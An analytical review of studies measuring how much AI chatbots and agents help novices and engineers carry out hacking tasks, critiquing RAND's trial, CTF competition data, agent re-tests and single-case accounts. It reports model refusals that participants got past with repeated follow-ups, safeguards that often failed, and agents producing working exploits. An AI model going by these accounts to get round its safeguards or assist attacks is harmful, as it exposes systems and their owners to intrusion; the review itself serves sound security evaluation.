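The technical participants' gain is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If 85% of them could already complete the easiest chain unaided, AI could have added at most 15 percentage points. The smaller gain might mean that AI is less useful to people with technical skills, or that the easiest chain was too easy to show how much it helps them. The harder chains don't show which explanation is right, because almost nobody finished them.

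### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect when there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p2−p1)²

p1 is the success rate without AI and p2 is the rate with it. The term in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance, which is greatest when success rates are near 50%. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

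For a rise from 30% to 48%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2496) / 0.0324, or about 111 people per group. The same 18-point gain requires different numbers from other starting points:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 54 |
| 10% | 28% | 71 |
| 30% | 48% | 111 |
| 50% | 68% | 113 |

RAND's trial had about 78 people with AI and 78 without. Even if every participant had been a novice, the trial would have been too small to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 48%. It could have reliably detected a rise from 10% to 28%, but only if at least 142 of the 157 participants had been novices.

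If the two tiers were about the same size, there were roughly 39 novices with AI and 39 without. A trial of that size has about a 38% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 48%, and about a 55% chance of detecting one from 10% to 28%. If the success rate without AI were 30%, AI would have to double it to 60% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations use 18 points as an example of a gain that a company or government would want to know about, not as an estimate of the true effect. The true effect may well be smaller, because 18 points is the larger of the two gains on the only chain that many people completed, and the largest result in a small study is often partly due to luck.

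Evidence for skill levelling would require a far bigger trial. If AI raised novices from 30% to 48% and technical participants from 60% to 65%, the gains would be 18 and 5 points. Reliably detecting that 13-point difference would take about 430 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,700 in all. Aguirre and colleagues are therefore right to call their evidence limited.

### What "not significant" leaves open

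A confidence interval is more informative here than "not significant", because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. With 39 novices in each group and a rise from 30% to 48% in the share who finish, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 39. This would rule out a large harmful effect but very little else, since AI could still be slightly harmful, make no difference, or more than double the number of novices who finish.

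The trial's best single estimate is that 2025 chatbots gave novices a gain of 18 points on an easy attack. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think the chatbots were useless to them, and someone responsible for a company's security would be unwise to plan as if the gain were zero.

The results from the harder chains are more conclusive because they don't depend on a difference between two groups. If 2 of the 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below about 9%. Low success rates vary less by chance, so even a fairly small trial can show that most people will fail. Nearly everyone who used a 2025 chatbot for eight hours failed to complete the harder chains, although RAND later found that an agent could complete them with little guidance.

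A biology trial from the same year shows that a result can rule out a large effect even when it isn't statistically significant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the series, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet (p = 0.759). The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better, so a gain of 18 points is well outside it. The trial was almost the same size as RAND's, but all its participants were novices and very few succeeded, so it could exclude effects that RAND's comparison on the easiest chain could not.

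Neither trial shows what novices could do with later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the biology participants' transcripts and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice. In one example, an older model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. Wrong advice seems to have contributed to the novices' failures, which many people had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill that a chatbot can't easily supply. If the same was true of hacking, better models could help novices more even if the novices themselves were no more skilled.

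People also get better at using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another warned that researchers can study only a few of the ways to cause harm, so finding no uplift on one doesn't rule it out on the others. RAND's trial had three attack chains, and most of its information about completion comes from one.

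### Onboarding and execution

Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help people throughout the chain. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to keep going.

An invented example shows how onboarding alone could produce the 18-point gain. Suppose a chain has four questions. Without AI, half of novices answer the first, and 80% of those who answer any question go on to answer the next. AI raises the success rate on the first question to 85% but leaves the 80% rate unchanged.

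| Question | Novices who answer it without AI | Novices who answer it with AI | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85% | 35 |
| 2 | 40% | 68% | 28 |
| 3 | 32% | 54% | 22 |
| 4 | 26% | 44% | 18 |

The uplift shrinks with each question because some of the extra people fail later questions, but it is still 18 points at the end. Execution uplift could produce almost the same result. If AI left the success rate on the first question at 50% but raised it on each later question from 80% to 95%, 43% of novices would finish. The two kinds of uplift can't be told apart from the completion rate alone, so it was useful that RAND recorded progress on each question.

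The distinction matters to defenders because onboarding uplift leads more people to start attacks they would otherwise have abandoned, while execution uplift makes people who can already start more likely to succeed. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for attackers made more persistent by AI. They also advise researchers to focus on bottlenecks, the steps where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

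Ordinary engineers would probably gain less from onboarding. They already know how to use a command line and read an error message, and they are used to spending a day stuck on a problem. The technical participants' 5-point gain fits this explanation, although it could also come from an easy chain or from chance.

AI may have helped more with the later questions than the pattern suggests. If AI gets weaker participants past the first question, those who attempt the second with AI are, on average, less skilled than those who attempt it without, which can hide a real benefit.

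Suppose that 50 of 100 novices answer the first question without AI, and 40 of those 50 (80%) then answer the second. With AI, the same 50 answer the first question, and so do 35 weaker novices. Of the stronger 50, 45 then answer the second question, up from 40. Of the weaker 35, 21 answer it, when only 15 would have answered it alone. The success rate on the second question is now 66 out of 85, or 78%, slightly lower than before even though AI helped both groups with it.

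Random assignment doesn't prevent this problem, because the selection happens afterwards, as some participants get through the earlier steps and others drop out. A researcher could avoid it by starting some participants partway through the chain, with the earlier steps already done. This would also better test what insiders could do, since they often start with a foothold.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, also found that AI helped novices get further. A "script kiddie" is an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's tools. The researchers had 38 novices make a total of 101 attempts at eight tasks, and compared those who had code from mid-2025 models with those who had only the internet.

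People with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and got further in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, was not significant. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks, which is plausible, since people with the code did better in both analyses.

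Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This may be weaker evidence of skill levelling than it seems. People who do badly once tend to do better the next time, because their bad luck rarely repeats in full. If the weaker performers were chosen by their scores without AI, some of the improvement would have happened without any help.

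### Faster among those who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. At those rates, a challenge that took four hours without AI would take a novice about 1 hour 50 minutes with it and a technical participant about 2 hours 50 minutes.

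Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because the comparison leaves out everyone who failed. The researchers assigned AI at random, but the novices who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it, so the comparison loses the main advantage of a randomised trial.

The bias can make AI look worse than it is. For example, if five novices would need 2, 3, 4, 10 and 14 hours to complete a challenge unaided, only the first three would finish within an eight-hour limit, in an average of 3 hours. If AI halved everyone's time, all five would finish, in 1, 1.5, 2, 5 and 7 hours, but the average would rise to 3.3 hours because it would now include the two slowest novices.

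Averaging only the times of people who finish can also make AI look better. Suppose three novices would finish unaided in 2, 4 and 6 hours, an average of 4. With AI, the first two take the same time, but the third follows a false lead from the chatbot and never finishes. The average for those who finish falls to 3 hours, although AI helped nobody and stopped one person from finishing. Basque and colleagues' study included three people who followed a false lead of this kind.

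RAND's figure could be too high or too low, and it may be based on very few people. If each group had 39 novices, and 30% finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it, that would be about 12 and 19 people. One or two unusually quick or slow people could noticeably change the ratio.

A fairer comparison would include every participant, so that it doesn't leave out the novices AI didn't help. Researchers can calculate the share of each group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on, counting people who never finish as unfinished at the eight-hour limit. The log-rank test in Meta's study works this way, and it would show whether AI helps novices finish sooner.

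### The models or their restrictions

Models refused to answer half of the participants with AI. Of those, 40%, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their restrictions. This is the right measure for a government that wants to know what the public can do with the chatbots on sale, because real users meet the same refusals. The results probably underestimate how much the models could help someone who didn't face those restrictions.

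A rough calculation indicates how much refusals lowered the measured gain of 18 points. If refusals cancelled the benefit for the fifth of people who needed three or more follow-ups and didn't affect anyone else, the gain without refusals would be 18 / 0.8, or 22.5 points. If they cancelled the benefit for the half of people who met one, it would be 18 / 0.5, or 36 points. The second case is extreme, since many people got past a refusal after one or two more messages. Both cases assume that the 18-point gain is accurate and that refusals were equally likely for people who would and wouldn't have gained from the AI.

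That assumption is doubtful, and for the same reason it would be misleading to compare people who met refusals with people who didn't. A model is much more likely to refuse someone who has found a weakness and wants help exploiting it than a novice who is still asking how to list the files in a folder. People who met refusals might therefore have got further than the others, even if every refusal slowed them down.

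Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a third group that used the same models without the restrictions. Comparing this group with the control group would show how much the models can add, and comparing it with the restricted AI group would show how much of that the restrictions take away. This would require the developers' cooperation and more participants, and the trial already had too few for a comparison of two groups.

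Other studies offer only indirect evidence. The novices in Meta's study had a model without moderation and still didn't complete an attack, so removing restrictions isn't enough when the model is weak. Yu and colleagues chose a model for their 2026 penetration testing study partly because it could do authorised work "without frequent safety-related interruptions". Their result should therefore be closer to how much a model can help when it rarely refuses, but the model, task and participants all differ from RAND's.

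Restrictions can also change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was designing a cybersecurity experiment, reported "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an update. RAND's trial lasted about five months, long enough for this to happen. An update wouldn't make the comparison unfair as long as people with and without AI took part over the same period, but the result would average over different versions of the product.

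Refusals are not a reliable way to keep uplift low. Che and colleagues found that safeguards often failed to stop models from helping with harmful tasks. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their use. The Decoder reported that in tests by the AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the hacking performance of Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. At the start of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

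## Live hacking competitions with AI assistants

Trials such as RAND's measure how far people get with AI help. Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM Research, studied why some people get further than others by reading what competitors typed to an AI assistant during a live hacking contest in 2025. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't measure how much the AI helped, but it shows how AI help works or fails.

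### Forty-one players over 24 hours

The contest was TribeCTF, which William & Mary hosts on its campus. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges with help from a security firm, so neither the players nor the models could rely on published solutions. Most were slightly harder than usual for a university contest. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, and all 17 together were worth 7,700.

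Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. The researchers used participants' ratings of their own knowledge of security topics to sort them into 12 with no expertise, 10 novices, 16 intermediates and 3 experts. Seventeen had never entered a CTF.

The assistant, CTFriend, was a chat window where players could choose among Anthropic's Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. It could search a library of security documents, but players generally ran the commands themselves and pasted back the output. The researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 players. According to *Code, Crack, Conquer*, William & Mary's article about the event, participants could also use other AI tools, so these messages don't cover all the AI use.

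One trained researcher labelled the messages for features such as prompt quality and whether a task succeeded. The same researcher relabelled 50 of the 168 chat logs three weeks later with broadly similar results, but this doesn't show that a second reader would have agreed.

### Asking for the answer

Before the contest, 80% of players expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, they most often delegated, pasting in the whole challenge with a request like "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the logs. Refining an idea with the AI, asking it to check an answer and rejecting its suggestions had an average prevalence of only 16%, although 41% to 63% of players had expected to do each.

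Of the 1,430 prompts that the researcher graded, 38% gave the AI little or no context, and only 23% gave it everything it needed. People with little experience of using AI succeeded in 27% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 62% for more experienced users. The less experienced users also ran into more AI errors and accounted for 91% of refusals, though the logs contain only 19 refusals. One player asked directly for a target's social security number, and the model declined. The way people phrased their requests may also have caused some of the refusals that slowed them down in RAND's trial.

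Even skilled players rarely stopped to check the AI's suggestions. They typically sent back a command's output 23 seconds after the AI suggested the command, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions before running them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed a selection of logs and thought players were often just an interface between the AI and the computer.

On harder challenges, this left players with little security knowledge stuck in what Tang and colleagues call "rabbit holes". They gave the AI too little information at the start, it chose a wrong approach, and they kept following that approach. Players who knew more could give the AI clues. One high-scoring team, for example, told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

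Some of the weakest players repeatedly sent the same challenge in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". They write that it succeeded only 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for novices. However, their appendix defines the 13% as the share of repeated requests that came with a *failure*. If the appendix is right, the 13% can't be compared with the novices' usual success rate, and the study hasn't shown that answer shopping was worse than what these players would otherwise have done.

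The paper's abstract describes teams delegating more as the contest went on, but the detailed results show this only for weaker teams and less experienced AI users. Such a player might ask early on which command would produce a particular output, and later ask, "What should I try next?" Stronger teams delegated most at the start, when they pasted in whole challenges and collected points for the ones the AI could solve alone. They then divided the rest into smaller tasks. Delegation wasn't a mistake in itself, but weaker players relied on it most when the remaining problems were hard and they were least able to notice an error.

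### Beginners who did well

A few beginners used the assistant much more effectively. One, labeled User 21, reported no experience in any area of security, and the logs supported this. User 21 kept asking the AI to explain things, then used the explanations to give it better tasks. This player solved several challenges and finished with the second-highest score among those with no expertise. User 21 said that the AI made several of these solves possible, but that not knowing what to ask was the greatest limitation.

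Skill with AI seemed to partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among players with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those with little expertise in either, 85% solved one challenge or none.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Someone with a high score had solved more than five, and had probably learned something about hacking by doing so. The comparison therefore can't separate skill with AI from practice at CTFs.

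The numbers are also inconsistent. The paper reports 22 players with low security expertise and 22 with low AI expertise. Since these totals are equal, the number of players low only in security expertise must equal the number low only in AI expertise, which the paper gives as three. But no share of three people is 64%, and the smallest group that could produce both 64% and 91% has 11 members. The researchers may have used different cut-offs for this comparison. In any case, the groups were small and players were not randomly assigned to them.

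### The human as the bottleneck

Tang and colleagues also tested four agents on the 17 challenges, running each with three Claude models. The best combination, a private company's agent with Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The paper gives the cost as $96.32 in its introduction and $95.32 in its results. It reports a running time of roughly four hours, but the average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time spent on challenges the agent failed.

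The players had access to the same models. If a model can solve a challenge by itself but a player using it can't, the way they work together must be limiting the model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the human was often the bottleneck, mainly because of poor prompts and missing context.

Poor prompts can't be the whole explanation, though. The developers of the best agent told it only to "solve the challenge", which is almost exactly what the novices typed. But the agent could collect the context that a novice doesn't know to provide, and the chat assistant couldn't. The novices were therefore held back partly because the chatbot left that work to them.

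Agents working without a human did not always do well. Another agent, from the Cybench research project, solved only three challenges with the same Sonnet 4.5 model, partly because its tools were too limited. The best-scoring agent's score fell to 1,100 points when it ran on the much weaker Haiku 3.5. Its second place was the best result from 12 combinations, each of which had up to three attempts per challenge with a growing budget. The human scoreboard included all 95 competitors, not just the 41 in the study, so it doesn't directly compare agents with people using CTFriend.

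A skilled person could improve the best agent's result. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and solved two by stepping in occasionally. This raised the score to 5,700 points, enough for first place. In one case, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to analyse the program's code instead. The developers had the advantage of knowing where the agent had failed, and a novice might not have recognised the problem.

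A larger student contest produced a similar pattern. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* reports that in the main 2025 event, 17 teams that prompted a model by hand solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined the two methods averaged 7.7. But the teams chose their own methods, and those able to build an agent were probably stronger to begin with. The averages also leave out teams that solved nothing.

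### NeuroGrid's 120 AI teams

Hack The Box, the company whose practice machines Meta used, ran a much larger comparison at its NeuroGrid competition in November 2025. Over 72 hours, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams each attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges.

Some coverage gave the impression that AI held weaker teams back. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) is an example. The company's own figures show that weaker teams solved *more* with AI. In Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, the AI teams' advantage is largest across the whole field and shrinks towards the top:

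| Teams compared | AI teams (approx.) | Human-only teams (approx.) | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 958 | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% of each group | 30 | 240 | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 12 | 96 | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 6 | 48 | 1.69 times |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team 32.

The claim that AI hindered beginners is based on speed. According to Hack The Box's press release, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. This may well be true, since Tang and colleagues saw novices get stuck in the same way. But the company calculated speed only from teams that solved a challenge. If AI helps slow teams finish, their times are added to the AI average, which can make AI look worse. RAND's completion times have the same problem.

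The average speed is also uncertain. The company's report describes AI teams as 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's article on the same results, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, describes them as marginally slower.

The headline figure of 3.2 depends on how the company averaged its results. For each challenge, it divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate, then took the mean of those ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 0.5% of the time, the ratios are 2 and 8, with a mean of 5. But the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

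A bigger problem is that 517 of the human-only teams, or 54%, tried at least one challenge and solved none. Among teams that solved at least one, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without it, a ratio of about 1.7. AI may have helped some teams solve a challenge when they would otherwise have solved none. But many of the human-only teams may have looked at a challenge or two and left, while AI teams were probably more committed because they first had to connect an agent to the competition.

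One entrant's account shows that an AI team could be very different from a novice with a chatbot. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes entering an AI-only event that offered $50,000 in AI credits as prizes and ran alongside a separate human-only version. 0ca had already developed a hacking agent, ran it on six machines at once, and later switched to commercial coding agents. The agents captured 38 of 45 flags and came fifth. 0ca solved no challenges by hand, and mainly started the agents and prompted them to continue when they stopped.

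The company's comparison also doesn't identify who the novices were. The company ranked teams by their results in the competition, then described the lower ranks as "early career" and the top 5% as "elite". A low-ranked team could have been experienced professionals who spent only an hour on the competition. The claim that elite AI teams were about four times faster is based on roughly six teams.

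Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells cybersecurity training to companies. Its report for security executives, "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025", advises them to train staff in both security and AI. A finding that AI is powerful but works best with skilled people supports that advice. The figures may still be correct, but the report gives no confidence intervals and doesn't adjust for team size or experience.

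### Strong teams with agents

The company's later results show why self-selection matters. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August 2026, covers a May 2026 contest for corporate teams. Only 54 teams registered accounts for AI agents, but 17 of them finished in the top 25. Agent accounts were 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. According to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), the people who brought AI help were the ones who needed it least.

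If strong teams are more likely to use AI, teams with AI will solve more challenges on average than teams without it, even if AI doesn't help. Suppose strong teams solve 60% of challenges and weak teams 20%, with or without AI. If 70% of AI teams are strong but only 20% of the others are, the AI teams will average 48% and the others 28%. AI would appear to raise the solve rate by 20 percentage points, even though the whole gap comes from differences in team strength. Hack The Box acknowledges that its August figures don't prove that agents caused the stronger performance.

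Those figures don't separate teams that used AI from teams that didn't. Hack The Box's contest rules let every team use AI for tasks such as writing scripts and interpreting data, but put autonomous solving out of scope. A team with no agent account could still have used a chatbot throughout.

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares newcomers across different years of picoCTF, a hacking contest popular with students that drew 14,286 participants in 2026. Including all newcomers, whether or not they used AI, avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, compared with nearly half in 2026. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge.

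Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, and the size and suddenness of the change make this convincing. But they couldn't see which tools people used, and differences between each year's challenges or entrants could explain some of the increase. The results also don't show how much the newcomers understood. Some participants ran agents that scanned systems and submitted wrong flags at high speed, and they apparently couldn't fully supervise them.

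In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report that players widely noticed a jump in AI performance around January and February 2026. TribeCTF and NeuroGrid both took place before much of this change. Macaulay and colleagues had asked the organisers of a university contest for beginners about their AI policy, and the organisers replied that language models weren't much help and no policy was necessary. Macaulay and colleagues later built an agent as an experiment, and it solved 20 of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

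## Tests in which an agent does most of the work, 2026

RAND's researchers found a similar jump when they gave the challenges from their own trial to an AI agent. Almost none of the trial's participants had finished the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, had solved every challenge in less than an hour each, at a total cost of under $20.

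The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person monitored the agent, but only to work around hung processes.

The re-test used newer models and also let the agent run its own commands, so it can't show how much each change mattered. Letting the agent run commands probably mattered a lot, judging by how well one agent did in Tang and colleagues' contest using a model that the players were using through a chat window.

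### An estimate without novices

The researchers ran the agent themselves, with no novices and no control group, so this was not an uplift trial. RAND didn't test whether a novice could get the same results from Claude Code. If one could, the uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 percentage points, since people almost never finish them unaided.

Some novices would surely fail where the researchers succeeded. Suppose that 70% install the agent, 80% of those get past any refusals, and 90% of those who get that far notice when a process has hung and restart it. About half would then finish (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%). The uplift would be about half of what the re-test implies, but still far more than the 18 points that novices gained on the easiest chain in the original trial.

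A proper test would need fairly few participants. Detecting a rise from 5% to 50% takes only about 12 people per group, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but a trial with 20 or 30 novices per group should show whether most of them can do what RAND's researchers did.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that another had made on the same target. They warn defenders that an agent could likewise exploit whatever an earlier intruder has left behind. This also complicates the measurements, since a model that starts from another's progress finishes sooner and at lower cost. But the total cost was so low that even doubling it wouldn't change the conclusion.

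### "Anyone who can install Claude Code"

RAND concludes that complex hacking tasks are now "broadly accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code". Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing it may daunt some non-technical people, but note that a chatbot can help them do it. A software engineer would have no trouble installing it.

The claim is plausible for exercises like RAND's, but a result can depend on expertise even when the prompt is simple. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a contestant describes using Claude Code with Opus 4.6 at a hacking contest in San Francisco. The prompt asked the agent only to solve the challenge and keep track of its progress, but the contestant had already set up a virtual machine with a large collection of specialist tools, including a reverse engineering program that the agent could operate. A novice might not know which tools to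 provide. Agents can often install what they need, so this may slow a novice down rather than prevent the attack.

Refusals are a more serious obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work, such as privilege escalation, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for approved defenders, responded to 95%. Approved defenders could also use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level guardrails, but that version still responded to only 2%. Most of the restriction therefore seems to be in the model itself, where users can't switch it off. RAND used Anthropic's models, so these percentages don't apply directly to its re-test.

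People can also avoid the restricted products. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are combining hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

The exercise also removed much of the need for skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. The study covers agentic coding in general, but hacking may well be similar. A CTF comes with a target, a goal and a guarantee that a solution exists, which settles most of the decisions about what to do. A real attacker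 has to make those decisions, and an expert would still have an advantage in making them.

RAND also predicts that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Later evidence supports only part of this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin, and none of them relied on new weaknesses. This fits RAND's expectation that agents would make known weaknesses easier to exploit. But the NCSC says the tools give attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacks. AI seems to be making attackers faster and cheaper, but this doesn't show that it turns novices into attackers.

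### A systems engineer on five competition challenges

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a study at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, followed one actual novice as she used an agent. The participant, who was also one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science undergraduate with about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. She had never tried hacking, and her only security training was one university course. Her background is close to that of the engineers a company might worry about.

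She used Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework that lets a language model operate standard penetration testing tools. The study began at the end of 2024 and lasted almost a year. It mostly used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are much weaker than the models in RAND's re-test. After practising on beginner challenges from one competition, she attempted five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried that competition and answered a survey.

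| Challenge and difficulty | Competitors who solved it | Novice with CAI | Her hours (competitors' mean) | Her attempts (competitors' mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed, beginner | 89% of 18 | Solved | 7 (1.8) | 19 (4.4) |
| Cyber-Gateway, easy | 100% of 7 | Solved | 1 (0.8) | 5 (1.7) |
| Nokia, easy | 100% of 10 | Solved | 1 (2.3) | 5 (2.7) |
| KDF_Dream, medium | 25% of 4 | Not solved | 10 (3.3) | 20 (2.3) |
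| 60-seconds-to-flag, hard | 50% of 4 | Solved | 4 (7.7) | 10 (5.0) |

Solving four of the five challenges is a good result for a beginner. The competitors who called themselves intermediate solved the first three challenges every time, KDF_Dream a third of the time and the hard challenge half of the time. Someone with those success rates would solve 3.8 of the five on average, so Schachner and Wachter have some basis for placing her among the intermediates. But they had data from only four competitors on each of the last two challenges. The competitors also chose which challenges to try, whereas she attempted all five.

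The paper's figures for KDF_Dream are inconsistent. One of three intermediates and the only expert solved it, which is two of four, or 50%, but the paper gives the overall figure as 25%. The discrepancy hardly affects the paper's conclusion about the novice, because she failed that challenge after 10 hours.

Her time on the hard challenge is less impressive than the table suggests. The competitors' times have a mean of 7.67 hours and a standard deviation of 9.07, which exactly fits three people taking 1, 4 and 18 hours. If that is what happened, she took as long as the middle competitor, and the slowest one accounts for most of her apparent advantage.

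CorpoFeed was officially rated the easiest of the five, but she was slower on it than every competitor in the survey. CAI couldn't use a debugger correctly, so she had to work out a location in the program's memory by hand. She succeeded, but someone without a technical background might have given up. A small failure in the agent can leave the person to do a difficult step, and the result then depends on the skill that the agent was supposed to replace.

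She also made more attempts than the average competitor on every challenge, for a total of 59 over 23 hours. Schachner and Wachter think this helped her learn, because she could explore many strategies quickly. It may also mean that neither she nor the agent was good at telling promising approaches from hopeless ones. Extra attempts do little harm in an exercise, but 59 attempts on a company's systems would give its monitoring software many chances to detect the attack.

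The study can't measure uplift, because she never attempted comparable challenges without AI. The competitors don't provide a fully unaided comparison either, since only 31% said they had no experience of using AI in their work, and 10% had used agents. The survey also relied on their own reports of how long they had taken the year before.

By the time she reached the five challenges, she was no longer a complete beginner. She had found the field intimidating at first and hadn't known "how and where to start", but said afterwards that she could do beginner-level tasks by herself. She valued the agent largely for its overview of possible approaches and for how it broke problems into steps. This resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's trial.

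### A reporter and a WordPress plugin

Competition challenges have known solutions, but in November 2026 Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, found a flaw that apparently nobody had reported. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he found, tested and reported it in six hours with the help of two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, a plugin that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use to manage files and edit code.

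The models seem to have worked mainly as chatbots here. One of them, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, helped Otto choose a target by suggesting WordPress plugins, especially those that handle files, as widely used software that might still contain overlooked mistakes. Otto then installed the plugin, opened its code and searched it as the model directed. Otto followed these instructions "like directions on a map", without yet understanding the terms in them.

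The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a site. The organisation that received the report confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and the flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This outside check shows that the flaw was real, unlike the invented flaws that misled some of Basque and colleagues' participants.

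CyberScoop describes the flaw as critical, but Otto doubts it will become one of the year's major incidents. An attacker would still need to trick an administrator. Otto also reported the flaw without exploiting it further, so the case covers finding and testing a weakness but not a full attack. Although Otto had no coding experience, a cybersecurity reporter knows that plugins are a common source of security problems and where to report them.

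### How much one case can prove

A single success shows that, by November 2026, a person without coding experience could find a real vulnerability with free AI models. It is very little evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as about 3%.

Selective publication makes the rate even harder to judge, because a reporter who found nothing in six hours would have a much less interesting article to publish. If 20 reporters each had a 5% chance of finding a flaw, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

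How much a case shows about the effect of AI depends on what would have happened without it. Otto didn't know what to look for in the code, and so almost certainly would not have succeeded in six hours without the AI. The Klagenfurt case is weaker evidence of an effect, because two of the four self-described beginners who tried CorpoFeed also solved it, and both who tried Nokia succeeded. A systems engineer might well have solved some of the easy challenges without an agent.

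Anthropic has published an account of its own staff that bears even more directly on what engineers can do. Engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. They did little beyond making the request, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of such a flaw.

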